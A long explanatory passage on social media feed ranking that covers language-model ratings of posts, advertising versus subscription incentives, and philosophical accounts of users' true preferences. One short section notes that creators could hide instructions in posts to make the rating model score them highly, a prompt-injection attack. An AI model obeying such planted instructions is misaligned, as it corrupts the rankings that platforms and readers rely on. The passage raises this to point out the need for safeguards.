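A model can misread a post if it lacks the context that readers have. "Let's cancel the election, what could go wrong?" is probably a joke if a comedian posts it and may be a threat if a minister does. The model in the X experiment rated only the text of posts. In the values study, GPT-4o also had images and links, but no information about the author. Average accuracy can be high despite such mistakes if irony is rare.

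The three studies recruited only Americans, so they provide little evidence about how well the method works in other countries or languages. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that handles a community's language poorly may miss anti-democratic posts from that community. It may also flag posts it shouldn't. The values paper cites members of minority groups who reported that platforms mistook their posts for hate speech when they quoted racist abuse to criticise it.

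The same paper cites research suggesting that language models tend to reflect Western values and left-leaning beliefs. It leaves open whether this affected its ratings, because there is no objectively correct score for how much a post expresses a value. The X experiment doesn't settle whether the model was politically slanted either. Its effects on feelings were similar for both parties, but the model could still have been stricter with one side's posts. A more direct test would swap the party names in otherwise identical posts and compare the ratings.

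Newer models may handle irony and unfamiliar languages better than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but a more capable model won't necessarily agree more with human raters. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older model, did about as well as GPT-4 on their scale. A platform would need to repeat the checks whenever it changed models.

### How wording and cutoffs change the ranking

A better model can't fix a bad rubric, and small choices in a rubric can change which posts move. Jia and colleagues added up the strength of all eight attitudes, while Piccardi and colleagues acted on a post only if it expressed at least four. Under the second rule, a post that called for violence and expressed two of the other attitudes would have stayed in place, while a milder post with four would have moved down.

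A model can also give the same post different ratings under the same rubric. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a setting that adds some randomness to its answers, so a post could get a 2 one time and a 3 another. Averaging several ratings would make the result more stable, but each extra rating costs money.

### Cost per post

The cost depends on whether the platform needs one rating per post or one for every user who might see it. If a rating costs a hundredth of a cent and a platform has 100 million new posts a day, rating each post once would cost $10,000 a day, and rating each post separately for 500 users would cost $5 million a day. The system with adjustable values avoids most of this expense because it can rate each post once and then apply each user's weights with simple arithmetic.

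Another way to save money is to request several ratings in one prompt. GPT-4o rated all 19 values this way, while Jia and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of their eight attitudes. In the X experiment, researchers first identified political posts, about a third of what participants saw, and checked only those for hostility. A platform could also train a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's ratings, although the smaller model would also learn the large one's mistakes.

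The extension in the X experiment also added a delay of about three seconds when people first opened their feeds. A platform could avoid most of this delay by rating posts when people publish them.

### Creators who write for the judge

Once creators learn what lowers a post's score, they can change their wording without changing their message. Under the rubric for undemocratic practices, for example, the Purple Party post's creator could drop the insults and the exclamation mark and still urge the governor to defy the court. Some people might find the calmer version less inflammatory, but its proposal would be just as undemocratic.

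Creators could also hide instructions in a post that tell the model to rate it highly, which is called prompt injection. Jia and colleagues say that developers would need safeguards against this. Publishing the rubric would help outsiders check it for bias, but it would also help creators evade it. The field experiment, like an ordinary A/B test, reached too few people to show how creators would respond.

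### What platforms have disclosed

In their 2026 paper on Bonsai, El Malki and colleagues write that recommendation systems powered by language models were not yet widely used on live feeds, partly because of cost, delays and safety problems. They add that major platforms were only beginning to test such ideas in their main products.

The company disclosures described in earlier sections don't show any platform ranking its main feed by a language model's ratings against a written standard. X's published weights apply to predictions of what a viewer will do, and Meta describes predicting engagement and survey answers.

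These disclosures don't rule out other uses of language models, such as labeling topics, finding posts that break a platform's rules, or producing training data for a smaller classifier. If one of those labels fed into a quality score, the model would be helping to judge posts even if the ranking formula didn't mention it.

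## Advertising, subscriptions and the cost of changing the objective

A company can find a ranking that its users prefer and still reject it. Some changes cost the company little, and several of the survey-based rankings described earlier raised engagement. Others reduce use, which is why Facebook softened its "bad for the world" demotions. How much a company loses when people spend less time on its platform depends largely on whether advertisers or users pay for the service.

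### Two revenue formulas

A platform funded by ads earns more from a user the longer she stays on it:

advertising revenue = time spent × ads per minute × price per ad

A subscription service earns the same fee each month however much she uses it:

subscription revenue = monthly fee × months retained

Imagine one platform of each kind. Both earn $10 a month from each user and lose 5% of their users every month, so the average user stays for 1/0.05, or 20 months. Both then adopt a ranking that cuts time spent by 10% but reduces monthly cancellations to 4%:

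| | Old ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 20 months | 25 months | +25% |
| Monthly revenue per user, ads | $10 | $9 | −10% |
| Lifetime revenue per user, ads | $200 | $225 | +12.5% |
| Monthly revenue per user, subscription | $10 | $10 | None |
| Lifetime revenue per user, subscription | $200 | $250 | +25% |

Both companies gain in the end, but the advertising company's monthly revenue per user first falls by 10%, to $9. It earns more per user overall only if monthly cancellations fall below 4.5%, because at that rate a user stays for an average of 1/0.045 months, or about 22, and brings in the original $200. The subscription company gains from any fall in cancellations because its monthly revenue per user stays the same.

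By the same rule, if a ranking cuts time spent by 0.1%, cancellations have to fall from 5% to below 4.995% to make up for it, and a platform would struggle to detect such a small improvement. The platform could instead replace the lost revenue by showing more ads. After a 10% fall in time spent, it would need to show about 11% more ads per minute, which might drive away some of the users the new ranking had retained.

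### What hiding toxic posts cost

The best independent evidence on how a less toxic feed affects ad exposure comes from an experiment with a browser extension. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text from a random group, without announcing the change.

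A classifier scored every post, comment and reply. The extension hid anything above 0.3, roughly the point at which three in ten people would call it toxic. This removed 7% of what the treatment group would otherwise have seen in the browser. The main effects on use were:

| Measure | Change per day | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
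| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

The researchers estimated that Facebook and Twitter together lost $440 in advertising revenue. At the Facebook price they used, $6.72 per thousand views, the company loses about 65 cents per person over six weeks when users see 2.3 fewer ads a day. That adds up to a large sum for a company with billions of users.

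On Facebook, the number of ads seen fell much more than time spent, which implies that people also saw about 20% fewer ads per minute. A 27% drop in ads is surprisingly large when the extension hid only 7% of content, so the exact figure may be unreliable. The direction of the effect is more certain, and the abstract of the version Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues posted in May 2026 still reports less time spent and fewer ads seen.

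Facebook could make up for the loss by charging more per ad if advertisers preferred a cleaner feed, but it would have needed to charge 37% more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers respond so strongly. Twitter's average price per thousand views fell from about $1.75 in 2022, the year Elon Musk took over, to $0.68 in 2023, but had risen to $2.23 by 2024. Many things besides toxicity affect those prices.

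The experiment was too short to show any long-term gain in retention. In the invented example, a 27% fall in ads seen would pay off financially only if the monthly cancellation rate fell from 5% to below 3.65%.

The lost time also doesn't show that users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but profanity made no significant difference.

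Replacing personalized recommendations altogether has a much larger effect. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that giving people random posts cut their time online by 35% over a month, or about five minutes a day among active users of Hindi-language content. A platform would have no reason to rank at random, but the result shows how much usage a company could lose if a new objective made its recommendations much less relevant.

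### A model of misleading ads

Changing who pays might give a company better incentives, and economists have used models to study when it would. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) model a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for a product. Each user who joins spends a fixed amount of time there, and the platform decides how much of it goes to ads.

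An ad gives each user a good or bad impression of the product, and sometimes the impression is good even though the product doesn't suit her. "Sophisticated" users know how often this happens, while "naive" users underestimate it.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the product suits half of all users. Ads give a good impression to 70% of the people it suits and 30% of those it doesn't, but naive users think the second figure is zero. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs about the chance that the product is right for them:

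| | Sophisticated users | Naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing an ad | 50% | 50% |
| After a good impression | 70% | 100% |
| After a bad impression | 30% | 23% |
| Average after seeing an ad | 50% | 62% |

In the model, people buy in proportion to these beliefs. Ads help sophisticated users choose better but don't raise their total purchases, because extra sales to some cancel out lost sales to others. Naive users buy more overall. The seller profits from their overconfidence, and the platform collects that profit as advertising revenue.

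If ads are only slightly misleading, the platform earns more from a subscription. If they are misleading enough, it offers a free service with so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Everyone is then worse off than if the platform didn't exist, because naive users buy things that don't suit them and their demand pushes up the price that sophisticated users pay.

The problem gets worse when the platform can offer both kinds of plan. It can then sell sophisticated users an ad-free subscription and still show naive users many ads, so it no longer has to hold back on ads for fear of losing the sophisticated users. This makes ads profitable in more cases. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can improve users' welfare.

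In this model, subscriptions avoid the harm from ads, but users gain nothing, because the fee equals the full value of the entertainment to them. The model also holds fixed the time users spend and the quality of the entertainment, so although it gives a reason to worry about ads, it gives no reason to think that a fee would improve how posts are ranked.

### A model of addictive services

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that can make their service more "addictive", which means that joining is worth less to the user but, once she has joined, an extra minute is more tempting. Infinite scrolling might have this effect. Users in the model foresee the addictiveness and join only the services that are worth joining.

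A free platform earns money from attention, so it may gain from being addictive. A paid platform in the model charges a fixed fee for joining and adds no addictive features, because they would only reduce what people are willing to pay.

Even so, people can be better off with the free services. Imagine a user with a fixed amount of spare time. A service without addictive features is worth 9 to her if she gives it all of that time and 6 if she gives it half. With one suitable choice of formula, the model gives these results:

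| Market | Value of each service | Fee for each | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Two free platforms | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| One paid platform | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Two paid platforms | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In the model, a single free platform already has all of the user's time, so addictive features would earn it nothing, and it is assumed to leave them out. Two free platforms each add these features to win time from the other. They stop when each service is worth only 4 to the user, because she would drop one of them if they added more.

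The two paid platforms offer better services, but their fees exceed the value of the improvement, so she ends up with 6 instead of 8. A single paid platform charges her the full value of the service.

This ranking of the four markets depends on her having a fixed amount of time to divide. If addictive features can also take time from sleep or work, a single free platform may keep adding them until its service is barely worth joining. Competition can then help her, because she can switch to another platform.

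The case for charging also depends on the fee being unrelated to use. In the model, the user decides once whether to join, knowing what will follow. A real subscriber can cancel every month, and if she tends to renew the services she uses most, the company again has a reason to increase her use. A fee is more likely to improve a feed if people consider its value when they renew than if they renew out of habit.

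### What Netflix measures

Ichihashi and Kim gave Netflix as an example of a service without advertising, but it now sells ads. In a July letter to shareholders, Netflix (2026) forecast about $3 billion in advertising revenue for the year, roughly 6% of its total.

Netflix still closely tracks how much people watch, but its reports show why a subscription company might value some hours more than others. In July it wrote that it had used engagement as "shorthand" for the value it delivers, but that "not all hours are equal". Live programmes were due to take just over 5% of its content spending in 2026 and provide only about 1% of viewing. A company paid by the minute would find that spending much harder to justify, but live events accounted for six of Netflix's ten best days for new sign-ups in the previous five years.

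Revenue can also grow without much more viewing. Netflix's revenue rose 13% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to more members, higher prices and more advertising. Hours watched rose only 2% in the first half of the year. In an earlier letter, Netflix said that members who love a title come back more often, which helps retention. It also said that its main internal measure of quality had reached a record, but gave no figure.

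These documents don't show that selling subscriptions has ended Netflix's reliance on engagement. StreamTV Insider reported that when an analyst asked in January how closely viewing was tied to cancellations and prices, co-chief executive Greg Peters confirmed that hours watched were still a key factor. A company whose viewing is growing slowly also has a reason to talk about quality instead of hours. From 2027, Netflix will publish its viewing report once a year, separately from its earnings. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* described this as Netflix giving less emphasis to another metric it had highlighted.

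Netflix also chooses and pays for its programmes, while a social platform ranks whatever its users post. A subscription wouldn't stop people from posting insults, and some subscribers would want to read them.

Spotify and YouTube sell subscriptions alongside free versions, but higher satisfaction among subscribers wouldn't show that the fee had improved the recommendations, because people who pay probably liked the service more to begin with. A better test would give a random group of free users the paid version at no charge, then compare them with the other free users on what the system recommended and what they thought of it.

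### Plans that combine fees and ads

Many paid services now show ads too. Among streaming companies that offer plans with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions carried ads in 2025, according to figures cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. Each extra hour those subscribers watch can bring in more ad revenue, as it does on a free platform.

If a company uses one ranking for everyone, its incentives depend on where most of its revenue comes from. Ads provided about 85% of YouTube's revenue in 2020, even though it also sold an ad-free plan. If YouTube and Netflix each adopted the ranking from the invented example, YouTube's revenue would at first fall by about 8.5% on those 2020 figures, and Netflix's by about 0.6%. Having a small group of subscribers therefore does little to protect a new ranking from the pressure to keep people watching.

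A social platform could also sell an ad-free subscription without changing how it ranks posts, so subscribers would still see the same quarrels.

A long experiment on Facebook suggests that removing ads alone would be worth little to most people. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary users with a random group who never saw ads in their feeds. It found no significant difference between the groups in how much people would need to be paid to give up Facebook. The 2024 version reported a median of $31.95 a month and ruled out a median cost from ads of more than about 10% of that.

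The estimate is fairly precise because the sample included about 53,000 people, though several of the researchers worked for Meta. It describes the median user, but people who choose to pay may dislike ads much more. The result fits the Acemoglu model, in which most of the harm comes from what people buy and the prices they pay, not from the annoyance of seeing ads.

Subscriptions create a different problem with people who rarely use the service. Say a company has 100 subscribers who pay $10 a month but haven't opened the app in six months. If it reminds them, 60 might start using it again and 40 might cancel, which would cost the company $400 a month. Months retained can therefore overstate the value of the service to subscribers. A platform funded by ads earns nothing from inactive users, so it would gain from sending the same reminder.

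A fee also excludes people. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models this for chatbots and similar services. In the model, if the company can only sell subscriptions, the half of users who value the service least get nothing. Ads make it worthwhile to serve some of them. The same trade-off would apply to social feeds if a platform offered its best ranking only to subscribers. People who couldn't afford the fee would keep the feed designed to hold their attention, and the company would depend even more on that attention once paying users had left that feed.

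### Quarterly results and competitors

Even a ranking that pays in the long run can look like a mistake for more than a year. Assume that both platforms in the first example had been gaining new users as fast as they lost old ones, and that the number of new users stays the same after the change. Their total monthly revenue would then develop like this:

| Time since the change | Platform with ads | Platform with subscriptions |
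|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −10% | No change |
| Six months | −5% | +5% |
| One year | −1% | +10% |
| Two years | +4% | +16% |
| Eventually | +12.5% | +25% |

The platform with ads would report lower revenue for about five quarters and take nearly three years to earn back what it had lost. Investors would see the fall immediately but would have to trust the company's forecast of the recovery. If managers expected to lose their bonuses or jobs before revenue recovered, they would have good reason to reject the change, even if they believed the forecast.

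A company that changes its ranking can't be sure the change will raise revenue later, because early tests measure a drop in time spent much better than later gains in retention. If a rival released a popular feature or a recession lowered ad prices in the meantime, the company would struggle to tell how much of its later revenue came from the new ranking.

A company that cleans up its feed may immediately lose some of its users' time, and the advertising money that comes with it, to rivals that haven't. In the toxic-content experiment, people spent more time on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, when the extension hid toxic posts on the three main platforms.

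Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* that breaking up Meta wouldn't solve such problems if each new company kept the same business model. The model of addictive platforms supports their claim when people have little spare time left for platforms to fill, because each company can then grow mainly by taking attention from the others. It doesn't always support the claim, since competition can also force a platform to offer something better.

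Competing platforms may even add more addictive features than is good for their own profits. Ichihashi and Kim show that if these features are expensive enough to develop, all the platforms would earn more under a shared limit on them. Users can't impose that limit by cutting down individually, because one person spending less time online doesn't change how a platform designs its service for everyone else.

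## Who decides what users really want

Even a company with no revenue at stake would have to work out what its users want when their words and actions disagree. A reader might tell a platform that she wants less political conflict in her feed, then read political arguments there every night. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for judging what she really wants, and these standards can lead to different feeds.

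### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated first-order desires, such as a desire to read an argument, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have other desires. A reader who wishes arguments didn't attract her has a second-order desire. Frankfurt (2005) explains that people can form such desires because they can observe their own feelings as if from a distance and approve or disapprove of them.

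Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who wants to be free of his craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say, in a phrase Rostbøll quotes, that "a force other than his own" moves him to take it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is happy to have the craving, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

A reader who is drawn to political arguments may regret it, be glad of it, or have no view, and her usage log could look the same in each case. If she regrets it, the feed should show her fewer arguments. If she is glad that politics absorbs her, the feed should keep them, even if she sometimes complains about the tone. If she has no view either way, Frankfurt's distinction doesn't help the platform decide. To find out which is true, the platform would have to ask whether she is glad that such posts attract her, not only whether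 she wants more of them. It would also have to ask more than once, in case she has had a bad evening.

A user's second-order desires, meaning her desires about what to want, may not deserve the final word either. She may disapprove of her interest in politics only because her friends look down on it, and then disapprove of herself for copying them. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that stopping at any particular level of desire is arbitrary. Frankfurt later admitted that his account of how a person commits herself to one desire was "terribly obscure", according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

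### What she would want with full information

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposed a standard that could overrule both the reader's answers and her behaviour. He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and perfect reasoning about how to reach her goals, and calls the improved person A+. What is good for A is whatever A+ would want herself to seek if she were in A's position.

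In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids, even though he finds them distasteful.

Railton asks what A+ would want for the reader rather than for herself, because her own situation is too different. A+ already knows everything and has no use for the news, but she might still want the reader to follow it. She would also know whether the nightly arguments made the reader lose sleep, taught her anything or helped her decide how to vote. Depending on the answers, the right feed might contain all of the arguments, a few or none.

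To apply this standard, a platform would need to know how the arguments affect her. It could randomly alternate calm and ordinary weeks, then compare how she slept, what she learned and what she thought of each week afterwards. But the results for one person would be very noisy, since effects on wellbeing were hard to detect even among thousands of people in the experiments described earlier.

An easier approach is to inform the reader and ask her again. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). A platform could show the reader how long she spent on political arguments last month and which of their claims proved false, then ask whether she wants to continue. But Railton warns that merely reflecting on preferences tends to change them. The platform would also choose which facts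 to show her, and that choice would influence her answer.

Railton's definition doesn't authorise anyone to act on the reader's behalf. A company could defend almost any feed by claiming that the reader would want it if she knew more.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people while leaving them free to choose, such as reminders and default settings. They said the aim should be to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains how this standard works in different situations.

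The standard of what users really want is easiest to apply when a user already has a clear preference. Sunstein compares this to using a GPS device, which picks the route after the driver chooses the destination. Similarly, a prominent button would help a user who wants a calmer feed but can't find the setting.

The standard also suits people who know they lack self-control. For example, the feed could hide political arguments after ten at night and let the reader restore them with one tap. As evidence that she wants this limit, the platform would need her request for it beforehand and her approval after a trial.

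Sunstein thinks many people would welcome such help. In what he calls a preliminary test, 70% of about 200 people surveyed online agreed that they had a self-control problem, though only 15% agreed strongly. The question mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving, and began with the statement that many people have such problems, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. The Phone Dashboard experiment is better evidence for social media, because participants gave up money to keep their limits.

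The standard gives less guidance when people would be content with either outcome. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary would like whichever health plan was her default, whether a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. The reader might likewise approve of either a calm feed or an argumentative one after using it for a month. Her judgement would be grounds for rejecting any feed she came to dislike, but not for choosing between these two. Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

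### Whether there is an inner chooser

The economist Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of its standard. One covers people who admit to a self-control problem. The other relies on "latent" preferences, which people would act on if they made no mistakes, and Sugden considers this interpretation openly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler accept the label, and that their standard is meant to limit what paternalists may do.

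A deeper objection is that there may be no latent preference to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell.

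They test the assumption with a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is, yet he may still find neither better overall. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front, and he has found no hidden preference despite reasoning perfectly.

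In an experiment described in the same paper, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They picked more unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this which choice was the mistake. Similarly, if a user asks for a calm feed at breakfast and for arguments at eleven at night, the platform can't simply assume that the breakfast request is what the user really wants.

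Infante and colleagues also challenge models that divide a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self and count only the deliberate self's preferences. They see no reason to assume that the deliberate self has consistent preferences of its own. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. On a feed, a similar mistake might be tapping a headline that promises an answer the article doesn't give.

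Sugden's alternative is to give people opportunities without trying to discover the preferences behind their choices. A platform could offer the reader a calm feed and an argumentative one, with a switch between them on every screen. It would need evidence that both feeds matched their descriptions and that she could switch easily, but it wouldn't have to decide which choice expressed her true self. It could also let her lock the argumentative feed at night if she wanted to.

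A platform that offers several feeds would still have to decide which one opens first. Preferences that depend on context can't determine which context people should be in. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) attributes this point to Sugden himself.

Some people think we can look for an underlying preference without assuming an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A platform could therefore look for the most coherent interpretation of everything the reader says and does. But her attitudes might fit together in more than one way. She could be someone who values calm and gives in to temptation, or someone who enjoys arguments and feels she shouldn't.

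### Whether engagement ranking is any less paternalistic

A feed that holds back posts a reader would open, for her own good, can be criticised as paternalistic. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues quote, contrast rational persuasion with "shaping" choices, which means steering people by using flaws in their decision-making. They argue that shaping reduces people's control over their own judgements even when it leaves every option open.

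Defenders of alternatives to engagement ranking can reply that engagement ranking also chooses for users. Thaler and Sunstein made a similar argument about a cafeteria, where the food has to go in some order. If the order affects what people take, the cafeteria's director can't avoid influencing them. They called the anti-paternalist position "incoherent" in such cases. A feed also has to put something first, and even chronological order favours people who post often.

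The reply refutes the claim that engagement ranking is neutral and only the alternatives interfere, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally acceptable. A restaurant has to list its dishes in some order, but that doesn't justify hiding the cheap ones or describing frozen fish as fresh.

Engagement ranking may not be paternalistic in the strict sense, because a company can use it without caring about the user's good. If the ranking exploits a habit she is trying to break, the better criticism is that the company is taking advantage of her. But one company's exploitation of its users doesn't justify another in managing them for their own good.

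It matters a great deal whether the reader asked for a change to her feed, knows about it and can reverse it. If she asks for less conflict and the platform applies a labelled filter, it is helping her towards her own goal. If staff secretly demote political arguments because they think politics is bad for her, they are also choosing the goal for her. That wouldn't be acceptable even if nobody complained. In the mock-feed experiment, warnings raised concerns about free speech but demotions didn't, perhaps because people didn't notice the demotions.

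### Choosing a question that gives the right answer

A platform can avoid the charge of paternalism by announcing that it is following its users' own answers. This is misleading if it has searched for a question that produces the answers it wants. Here are some invented results for a company that already plans to demote certain political posts:

| Survey question | Favourable answers, ordinary posts | Favourable answers, posts it plans to demote |
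|---|---|---|
| Was this worth your time? | 60% | 59% |
| Do you want more posts like this? | 55% | 57% |
| Is this post good for the world? | 50% | 25% |

The company could use the last question and truthfully report that people rated these posts poorly, but it would leave out that the same people wanted more of them. The reader who enjoys arguments every night might sincerely give both answers.

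Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. The claim mentioned earlier, that Facebook chose "good for the world" in this way, is plausible but thinly supported. The workshop paper cites a 2023 post by Cunningham, its first author, for this claim, so the two aren't independent sources.

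The paper also quotes an internal Facebook document from 2020, which says the question "is meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". The quotation shows that Facebook had demotion in mind when it used the question, but not which other wordings the company tried or why it rejected them.

Comparing a new question with existing measures can also be good practice. A question meant to detect misinformation would be useless if its answers were unrelated to accuracy. It becomes a problem when a company uses the question to detect posts it already considers harmful, then presents the results as a request from users. The company could avoid this by publishing every wording it tested, along with the results, or by asking people directly whether they would support demoting such posts.

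### Preferences that the feed helps to form

Even an honest survey may measure tastes that the feed has created. Sunstein imagines Jonathan, who likes to talk on his phone while driving until vivid warnings change his mind and he can't understand why anyone would do it. His approval seems reassuring because the warnings were about a real danger. But Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother, and concedes that approval produced by the people in charge isn't entirely comforting.

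After a year on an engagement feed, a reader may learn to enjoy arguments, while a calm feed could equally lead her to find politics dull. The feed's influence wouldn't make either taste false, since families, schools and newspapers also shape what people like. But because the feed helped create her new taste, the company can't use that taste as independent evidence that the feed was right for her.

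Researchers could get better evidence by giving people each feed for several months, in random order, and then asking them to choose with no default. If 80% of those who used the calm feed last prefer it, and 70% of those who used the argumentative feed last prefer that one, the answers mostly reflect what people are used to. If majorities of both groups choose the calm feed, the case for it is much stronger. Infante and colleagues describe a similar rule that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed for welfare economics, which is to rely on preferences that stay the same across contexts and accept that the others remain ambiguous.

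### People outside the audience

Suppose everyone who sees a post humiliating a local councillor enjoys it, and would still enjoy it after careful thought. A feed that perfectly followed its viewers' reflective preferences would promote the post, even though it harms her. Better surveys of viewers wouldn't fix this. Asking them whether the post is good for the world encourages them to consider her, but they may not know that she has started receiving threats.

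Sunstein separates nudges that protect other people from nudges that help the person choosing. Railton allows that some people's own good may include things that others find repulsive, and explains much of the objection to cruel desires as a moral one. A platform that demotes the post to protect the councillor isn't being paternalistic towards the reader, so it doesn't need to claim that she would secretly prefer the change. It should say that it is protecting the councillor, and its evidence should come from the people the post affects.

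Other effects spread too widely for any viewer to report. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say ranking changes affect them in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture. If a feed stops showing local news, a newspaper may have to close, and people who never used the platform lose it too.

### Who could decide instead

The simplest remedy is to let users choose. According to Trattner, the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, but that option wouldn't give the reader the personal feed with less conflict that she asked for.

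Few people change their settings, so the default feed matters more than the range of alternatives. Trattner writes that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. The company could base its default on what people choose after trying several feeds, and show everyone how to change it. But user choice doesn't protect the councillor, because people who enjoy attacks on her could choose a feed that shows those attacks.

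Independent ranking providers would take some of these decisions away from the company. The reader could let a newspaper, a charity or a small software firm rank her feed, much as Bluesky's users can already choose feeds from outside developers. A provider paid by its users might have less reason to keep her scrolling. But it would still have to interpret the same conflict between what she asks for and what she does, and it would need data about her and perhaps her friends. Some providers would probably specialise in outrage. Most people might never switch providers, so someone would still have to choose the default.

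A panel of users could help choose that default. Its organisers would invite people at random, pay them, show them the evidence and give them time to discuss it. The company could run the panel itself, but an outside body would be better because the company could control the outcome by choosing the questions and the evidence. Unlike an ordinary survey, a panel could hear from the councillor and weigh her interests against the audience's. It couldn't discover what an individual reader wants, and its members might differ from the people who declined to take part. The panel would have little influence unless the company had to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why it hadn't.

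Published objectives would let outsiders judge all of these arrangements. X's weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but not what benefit X expects from favouring replies. A more useful statement would name the goal, the evidence behind it and the people who approved it, so that outsiders could check whether the feed worked as promised. Trattner suggests testing, for example, whether a topic a user has excluded comes back before the agreed date. But publication wouldn't give anyone the power to change a bad objective, and detailed rules would help creators game the ranking.

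These remedies could work together, with a panel reviewing the default, users free to change it or pick another provider, and separate rules protecting people outside the audience. Infante and colleagues advise economists to present their models as useful simplifications, without claiming to have found people's hidden preferences. The company could then follow the same advice by telling the reader that her feed follows the request she made in the morning until she changes it. She could understand that rule and object to it, even if nobody can say which of her wishes is the real one.
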